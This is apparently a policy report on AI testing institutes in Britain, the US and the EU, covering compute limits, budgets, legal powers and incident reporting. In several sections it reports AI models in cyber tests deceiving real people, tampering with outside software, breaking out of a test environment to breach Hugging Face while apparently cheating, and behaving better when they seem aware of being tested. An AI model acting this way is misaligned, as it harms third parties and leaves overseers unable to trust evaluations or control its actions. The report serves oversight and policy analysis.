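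In this later work, AISI's researchers raised the token limit step by step and recorded how the score changed. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on the model's capability. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when given 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens; a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

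Models need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most relevant to serious harm. AISI estimates the length of cyber task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, that length was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million.

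The limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra computing. Using the lower limit, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate would give a doubling about every three months, although the two figures cover different periods.

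Extra computing does not improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

The higher token limit can add a lot to a testing budget. AISI's analysis used 78 of its own cyber tasks, and ten attempts at each would take at most about 2 billion tokens at the lower limit and 39 billion at the higher. Longer runs also produce longer transcripts to check for cheating. AISI now tests at several limits and is trying to predict results at high limits from runs at lower ones. It has also released a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

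### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026 AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, two models took 19 unsanctioned actions in which they tried to deceive real people and tamper with real software. AISI's *Incident Report* traces 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35.

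On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect outside the test. It admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert. Some of those people were members of the public who did not know they were dealing with a government test.

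AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The models therefore had not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as testers commonly do to measure a model's full ability.

### Why AISI did not prevent it

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its general security monitoring caught the problem, but it had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran. The instructions did not tell the models to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for safety-trained models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but some models went out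 of bounds even with correct instructions.

AISI already had evidence against its assumption about internet access. Its cheating study, published four days before the first unsanctioned action, described a model that was given an accidentally impossible task and used the internet to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert. AISI then strengthened its systems but kept internet access as standard in its cyber tests. In April, AISI had reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out which organisation was running it, despite countermeasures. AISI seems to have had no procedure requiring its cyber testers to reconsider their set-up when colleagues made such findings.

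Other testers made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber tests built by an outside partner. A configuration error had connected its models to the open internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, after several of its teams had worked on security with help from the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that AISI had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments, as it had promised. Internet access used to be the default, but staff must now justify it for each test. AISI had also promised new checks that tasks were correctly specified and solvable.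 Errors in task design are hard to eliminate, as the head start in the Zero Energy results showed in December.

The institute also based a new test on the incident. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra took similar unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

In August, AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still settling the scope. The detailed analyses published on 23 October came from AISI and Anthropic, the two organisations most directly involved. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI re-created the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often stated in its reasoning, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.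 Other developers' models gave similar results.

This makes it harder to interpret good behaviour in a test. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being tested (XenoSpectrum, 2026). If awareness is the reason, the same models might behave worse in ordinary use. Tight controls could worsen this problem by making a test look less like the real world, so AISI is trying to restrict internet access without losing too much realism.

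### What safe testing adds to the bill

Developers often let a public tester switch off a model's safeguards, which makes the model more dangerous than any version a customer can obtain. The tester therefore needs infrastructure that contains the model however it behaves, a principle that AISI (2026) has since adopted. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and practice in shutting a test down. Good security also helps a tester without legal powers keep its access to models, since a developer could reasonably withhold a model from an institute that might lose control of it.

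The cost of live monitoring goes beyond the software. 25 July was a Saturday, and the alert came the following Tuesday. A tester that runs models over a weekend has to either pay people to watch them or let software stop a run without human approval. Automatic stops will sometimes ruin a legitimate and expensive test.

Security staff also have to deal with human attackers. METR (2026) reported that thieves had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. After an incident, the same staff may have to search old tests for behaviour that nobody noticed. When Anthropic did this, its first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. AISI could ask the NCSC for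 help, but a testing institute in a smaller country may have to hire or borrow that expertise.

Re-examining assumptions mostly takes staff time. For each test, someone has to write down the assumptions behind the judgement that it is safe to run, such as that models will not use internet access against strangers, and the evidence that would change that judgement. It makes sense to review these assumptions before testing each substantially more capable model, and whenever a model does something its testers did not expect. A yearly review would be too slow at the current pace of progress.

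## The US testing centre: what its mandate would cost

Most companies that build frontier models are American, but the US government's testing centre has about a sixth of AISI's money. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. Like AISI, it tests models and has no regulatory powers. An outside group has priced each of its official tasks, which gives an unusually clear idea of what government testing capacity costs.

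### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. It initially tested models and developed ways to manage their risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

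The centre went on testing American models for dangerous abilities, but the Commerce Department also told it to look for backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to control a system) in rival countries' AI and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan added more tasks, including tracking AI progress around the world and building tests for national security risks. These were recommendations to agencies, not legal duties.

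The change to CAISSI was mostly a change of wording. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to GovCIO's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. The centre had its new name by October. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 wording on foreign systems almost unchanged, with "SI" in place of "AI". It sets the centre's focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and does not mention loss of control, which AISI tests for.

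### People, agreements and money

In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times the centre's staff. If AISI employs about 100 people, the American centre has at most about 33. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Transformer counts the team among the strongest technical groups in Washington.

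The centre has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April 2026. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head, according to MeriTalk.

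The centre's agreements with developers are voluntary, but their written terms are generous. Slides from NIST (2026), dated March, describe access to models before and after release, confidential exchange of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that testers can attack a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the centre since the Biden administration. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported an expansion, and the Commerce Department posted a description of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on its website, then removed it the same month without explanation. The centre also has agreements with outside evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which give it private tests that it did not have to build.

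CAISI's good access has not yet produced many visible results on American models. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference, since CAISI may report faults that a company then fixes without crediting it.

Congress allotted the centre "up to" $10m for fiscal 2026, in wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. A $10m loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, brought that year's total to about $15m. The loan did not extend into fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, so the centre loses a third of its budget unless something replaces it.

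The administration requested more for fiscal 2027, $27m by one count and $28m in June slides from NIST. Whether the centre will get the money is unclear. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill on 13 May on a party-line vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026). The committee's Democrats put NIST's research money in that bill at $725m, a cut of $119m. The president's request would cut it almost as much, so the centre would have to expand while NIST's overall research budget fell.

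### What the present budget buys

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the centre's output. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026, and the centre finished its assessment on 8 July. It had already evaluated models from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

The testers downloaded the model and ran it on rented servers that they controlled, so Z.ai could not see the tests or alter the model. To check their set-up, they first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. They then compared GLM-5.2 with American models on software, science, mathematics and hacking. The American models they used had the companies' outer safeguards switched off.

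| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a web browser's code | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Capture-the-flag hacking tasks | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| School mathematics contest, 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |

The centre combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker. It can place models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. Overall, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, an American model from six months earlier. In hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

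The assessment also corrected Z.ai's claim that its model, GLM-5.2, ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that the centre had built and that Z.ai could not have trained its model on.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that testers gave it without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. The biology test measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so it is weak evidence of how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

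The centre's job includes promoting American AI, which gives readers reason to question its verdicts on Chinese competitors. But its assessment of GLM-5.2 doesn't read like advocacy. The centre called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found it harder to hijack than the other open-weight models tested.

### A price for the whole list

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the annual cost of two versions of the centre. A "limited" centre would cost $26m and could run basic tests, write baseline standards and warn officials about the main risks. An "equipped" one would cost $84m and could do everything the administration had assigned to the centre. IFP grouped the tasks into four workstreams. The staff numbers below come from dividing each cost by IFP's figure of about $350,000 per employee.

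| Workstream | Cost, equipped centre | Staff implied | What a limited centre would lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 | Joint work with DARPA, the military research agency; hackathons |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 | Anything beyond basic tests and baseline standards |
| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 | Frequent, comprehensive testing; close work with intelligence agencies |
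| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 | Standards for responding to AI incidents; help in protecting companies' AI secrets |

The $350,000 is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplied this by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. IFP used the same figure for everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

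IFP also assumed one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, in line with AISI and METR. It added 10% to the staff bill for other overheads, then added 10% of that total for contracts and grants, which pay for outside specialists, and 8% of it for computing. Since the factor of 1.8 already includes running costs other than pay, the 10% for overheads may count some of them twice.

The four workstreams come to $52m. Working backwards from $84m leaves about $12.7m for leadership and support, or about 36 people. IFP's ratio would give only 15 to 25, so the extra people are presumably directors and staff who brief other departments.

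The method is easy to apply to a centre of another size. Suppose a government wants 60 technical staff, with one support employee for every eight. That makes 67.5 full-time posts, which at $350,000 each cost $23.6m. Overheads of 10% raise this to $26.0m. Contracts then add $2.6m and computing $2.1m:

$23.6m × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $30.7m

Each employee, technical or not, therefore adds about $454,000 a year to the total budget. Dividing the centre's current $15m by that amount gives 33 people, the same as the upper limit implied by Transformer's comparison with AISI. This match suggests that IFP's figure for the cost per head is about right.

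### Two assumptions that look too cheap

IFP expected that tests, once built, could "run for many years before needing major updates", so engineers could build the first set and then move to other work, such as running the tests. The tests that matter most are unlikely to last that long, since in 2026 models beat AISI's hardest cyber range within months. In the centre's own GLM-5.2 comparison, all four models scored at least 97% on mathematics questions from 2025, so those questions could no longer distinguish a Chinese open-weight model from the best American ones.

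The equipped centre would have about 70 people developing tests and standards. If IFP assumed that half of them would move to other work after the first few years, replacing those 35 would cost about $16m a year and raise the total to about $100m. IFP doesn't publish such a split, so this is only an indication of scale.

Computing at 8% of the base comes to $2.1m in the 60-person example. This is plenty for question-and-answer tests but too little for long hacking tasks on many models. AISI's set of cyber tasks could use up to 39 billion tokens per model at its higher token limit, which would cost $195,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. AISI has tested about 15 models a year. At that rate, the cyber tests alone would cost up to $2.9m a year at the higher limit and about $150,000 at the lower one, before any work on biology, safeguards or software.

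Real bills may be smaller, because many runs stop before the limit and developers sometimes give testers free access. But even if computing took 25% of the base, raising the 60-person centre's cost from $30.7m to $35.1m, staff would still account for most of the money.

IFP found its $84m about equal to AISI's £66m budget. AISI also has priority use of public supercomputers that its budget does not pay for, so the comparison makes the American figure look slightly more generous than it is. IFP also calculated that the United States would spend $850m a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to its centre as Britain devotes to AISI. This comparison is weaker, because testing a model costs the same in a large country as in a small one, and there is no obvious reason for the budget to grow with the size of the state.

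### From $20m to $100m

Politicians have reached similar figures with less detailed calculations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told a hearing in July 2026 that the centre needed "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His bill, H.R. 9363, provides $20m. He proposed an amendment to raise this to $100m but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the exact need. Transformer's explanation is that House rules stop such a bill from exceeding a $20m ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other signatories, including companies and universities, sent Congress a letter asking for more money but named no figure.

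IFP's method shows roughly how many people each amount would support.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | Fiscal 2026 appropriation without the loan | 22 |
| $15m | Money available in fiscal 2026 | 33 |
| $20m | Obernolte's bill | 44 |
| $26m | IFP's limited centre | 57 |
| $28m | Request for fiscal 2027 | 62 |
| $84m | IFP's equipped centre | 185 |
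| $100m | Obernolte's estimate of the real need | 220 |

IFP suggested several ways to pay for growth without waiting for Congress. The most substantial is to move money from the rest of NIST's research budget. This is harder to recommend since the proposed cuts, because it would take money from laboratories that are already losing it. Another is a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, which could pay to set up a laboratory but not to staff it. Other agencies could also buy tests from the centre, though IFP considers this too piecemeal to support even the limited version.

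### Leaving more of it to industry

There is a reasonable case for keeping the centre small, because AI companies already have the engineers, the computers and the unreleased models. They test general abilities well, as IFP accepts, and a government team that repeated all their work would spend scarce money to learn little. Much of the research on backdoors can happen outside government, and other agencies know more about weapons. This view also has political support. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order Trump signed in June, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". In October the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to work with six developers. It may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities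 for White House AI task force*.

The savings would be smaller than they look, because IFP's budget already assigns few people to general capability tests. Most of the money goes to work that American companies have less reason to do or cannot credibly do themselves. Buyers would have grounds to doubt an American company's assessment of a Chinese rival's model, and when companies test their own models for biological risk, officials need somebody who can judge whether the tests were any good. An industry standards body would not remove this need and might increase it. The limited centre, at $26m, is probably close to the minimum for a government that wants to check what companies tell it, and even that figure may be too low because the tests soon become outdated.

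### Pay, hiring and a place in law

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed at the July hearing that the centre needed more resources. He said it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in private companies, and that the centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty".

The ordinary federal pay scale stops at about $195,000, close to the £145,000 limit for most of AISI's staff at recent exchange rates, so pay alone does not explain why AISI is so much larger. IFP thinks the centre would have to exceed the federal limit to hire senior researchers and team leaders, using special categories for senior scientists or posts exempt from the normal hiring rules. In the 60-person example, raising 20 salaries to $300,000 would add about $4.9m to the budget by IFP's method, slightly more than it would cost to triple the computing allowance.

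A person who takes a large pay cut for two years also wants to know that the job will last. The centre has no basis in statute, so an administration can rename, redirect or close it without asking Congress. Three bills would change this. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which has sponsors from both parties, would establish the centre within NIST and widen the government's authority to hire technical experts. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also has a section on the centre. Obernolte's bill has advanced further than the other two, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in June.

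The centre would still not be a regulator. Under the Senate bill, it would work from public information or what companies volunteer. A separate draft backed by Obernolte would give it more authority by having it license the private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its advice. That draft would also move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because they worry that Commerce's purpose of promoting growth may conflict with testing for danger. A move could bring better computers or closer ties to intelligence work, but it would also put a small staff through another reorganisation.

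### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out an executive order that Trump had signed the week before. At the time, officials were growing more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story.

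The executive order had given part of the centre's field to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber security agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the NSA would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the process duplicated work the centre already did. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

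Secrecy can be justified for methods of attack, but a general pause also withholds findings that would help people defend themselves. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made a similar argument in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked them to allow publication where possible and pointed out that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

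Three weeks later, on 17 July, the centre published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), nine days after the testers had finished. Either the pause had ended or it did not cover Chinese models, and the government has not said which. The report also included scores for Mythos Preview and other American models, though only for comparison. None of the bills would necessarily prevent another such order, because a law can guarantee that the centre exists without protecting its right to publish.

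Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give testers more influence over decisions, which they badly lacked when the government responded to Mythos that spring. It would also put them under one of the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing.

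The centre has continued to publish its methods. On 24 November it released draft guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment. Other testers can use such guidance whether or not the centre is allowed to share its own results from using it.

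## The EU AI Office: strong legal powers and a small evaluation unit

The British and American testing centres get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission's AI Office has had legal powers since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines. These powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. But just before the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

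Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but they had twelve months to adapt before the Commission could enforce them (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The heaviest duties, in Article 55, apply to models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Many developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a list of risks to assess.

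### Four powers and the skills they need

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. An engineer has to help lawyers write these requests, because asking for "all evaluation results" could bring in thousands of pages that reveal little. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the model had at each task, how many tokens it could use, whether its safeguards were on, and what happened in the runs that failed. The person who reads the answers also has to notice what is missing, such as the token limit behind a hacking score.

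Scores in a developer's safety document can depend on choices that look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it, but it risks overstating the model's abilities to avoid understating them. An official who took it for a technical detail would misread the scores.

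Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can require access to the model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, before evaluating a model.

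Using this power requires all the skills described earlier for AISI, from threat modelling to interpretation. Staff must also know what access to ask for. The AI Office could demand a model's full written reasoning, which AISI could not always get, but only if its staff realise before the test that they will need it. They will also need a secure place to run a model with its safeguards off, which AISI found difficult even after years of practice.

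**Article 93** lets the Commission require a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is hard to specify a remedy that a developer can carry out and the AI Office can check. Since AISI has jailbroken every system it tested, no company could obey an order to make jailbreaks impossible. An order to make jailbreaks take a skilled team at least a certain number of hours would be more realistic, but the AI Office would then need a skilled team to test the result. Recalling an open-weight model would have little effect on copies already downloaded.

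Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum would be €600m, or about eleven days' revenue. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request, without proving that its model is dangerous.

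A fine for an unsafe model would be much harder to defend than a fine for not answering a request. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, where its engineers could argue that the test sample was too small, that the model had cheated or that the conditions were unrealistic. The AI Office would need complete records, results that another team could reproduce, and staff able to explain both to judges. An evaluation that helps AISI start a useful discussion with a developer might not meet this standard.

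### What 36 people can do

The unit is roughly as large as the American centre and about a third the size of AISI, but unlike either, it has to enforce a law. Some of its 36 staff are presumably lawyers, policy officers and administrators, so fewer could design or run an evaluation.

AISI tests about 15 models a year, or one for every six or seven employees. At that rate, 36 people could test about five models a year if they did nothing else. This slightly understates what the Commission's unit could do, because AISI's staff also do a lot of research. However, the Commission's tests could take more work because, unlike AISI's, they have to stand up in court.

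The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff in total, but many of them work on other things, such as promoting European AI and robotics or applying the AI Act's rules on finished products.

Recruitment is in some ways harder for the AI Office in Brussels than for AISI in London, which has more freedom over pay and where it recruits. The Commission has hired technology specialists for the AI Office as contract agents, a category of temporary staff. EU staff rules put them on a fixed pay scale, normally require them to be citizens of a member state, and generally limit their time at the Commission to six years. The citizenship rule excludes most of the British and American engineers with experience testing frontier models.

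*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a letter sent to EU leaders the following month by three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They called for the capacity to verify such claims, including how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

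Martino Lena doubts that more evaluators would be enough, because they would still be assessing companies against standards that the companies had largely set. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make judgements that science cannot settle, such as when to stop testing. Each developer would have to state and explain its decision at each point. This would suit a small unit, which could compare companies without first working out where each had hidden its assumptions, though someone would still need the expertise to judge the companies' reasons.

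### Borrowed expertise

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to help the Commission. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members. Members must be independent of AI developers. They advise on testing methods and on which models count as posing systemic risk. They can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, which can be grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair.

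The panel gives the AI Office access to people who would not take a full-time job there. The panel is best suited to questions an expert can answer in a few days, such as whether a company's threat model for biological weapons makes sense. It cannot easily replace a team that works on one model for weeks, monitors the runs and reads the transcripts. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

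Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that two other EU bodies, the Joint Research Centre (the Commission's in-house science service) and ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European systems. Open-weight models are a sensible place to start because getting access to them doesn't require invoking Article 92. The work also gives the two bodies practice before the Commission has to test a closed model against its developer's wishes.

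The Commission hires contractors for other skills. In 2025 it invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety worth about €9.1m in total. Five of the six lots each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. Contractors were to develop threat models and tests and monitor how each risk changed. The sixth lot was for software to run evaluations of AI agents.

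This is a reasonable way to get a virologist's knowledge without employing one. But the whole sum is less than AISI spends in two months, and contractors also create work for the AI Office's staff, who have to write the specifications, check the tests and update them when models become too capable for them. If the office lacked the skill to build a test, it might also struggle to judge whether the one it bought was good. Conflicts of interest are another risk, because few organisations can do this work and some of them also work for developers.

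### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes a letter entitled "Simple request for information". It asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models, online and physically, from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the way models are used after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said some had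 received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions.

Companies must answer. If one does not, the Commission can send a further demand and then fine the company. It can also evaluate the model and order specific measures.

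The questions suit an office with many lawyers and few testers. Officials can learn a lot about a company's security and its treatment of outside evaluators from documents and interviews. The question about access is particularly useful because the AI Office may not need to repeat tests that outside evaluators have done properly. The answers would not show what a model can do, however, because a company might have excellent procedures even though nobody had correctly measured its model's abilities.

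By October the Commission was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents over the summer in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The subjects Virkkunen listed match those of the August letters, so these may have been the same requests.

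In November the Commission questioned both companies again, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was asking for a basic count of incidents about four months after the most serious one, though it may have known some of the answers and wanted them on the record.

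### How Brussels learned about the Hugging Face breach

That incident happened in July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Two models, including the flagship Sol, escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

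Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a corporate blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Herbosch (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the report did not arrive before the blog post.

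The enforcement powers were not yet in force in July, but they probably would not have helped the Commission learn of the incident much sooner, because officials need some reason to look at a company before they can use any of the four. Early warning depends mainly on Article 55, which had required developers for almost a year to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives developers up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it, so even a report made on time might arrive after the news had become public.

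Other incidents suggest that the duty to report is a weak source of information. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online library of software, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

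OpenAI may not have broken the law in either case, because the AI Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Euractiv suggests that the company interprets the reporting duty narrowly. The vague threshold lets developers judge first whether an incident is serious, and they have reasons to decide that it is minor. A lower threshold would bring in many more reports, and the 36-person unit would need someone to sort through them. The AI Office could start by defining, with examples, which actions by an AI agent outside its test environment developers must always report.

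The Commission has responded publicly by pressing the companies. In early September it warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. Later that month a spokesperson said the Commission was in touch with OpenAI and others about planned changes to how they control their models. In October Virkkunen said it was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the rules. These statements do not address Benifei's complaint about how late the Commission found out.

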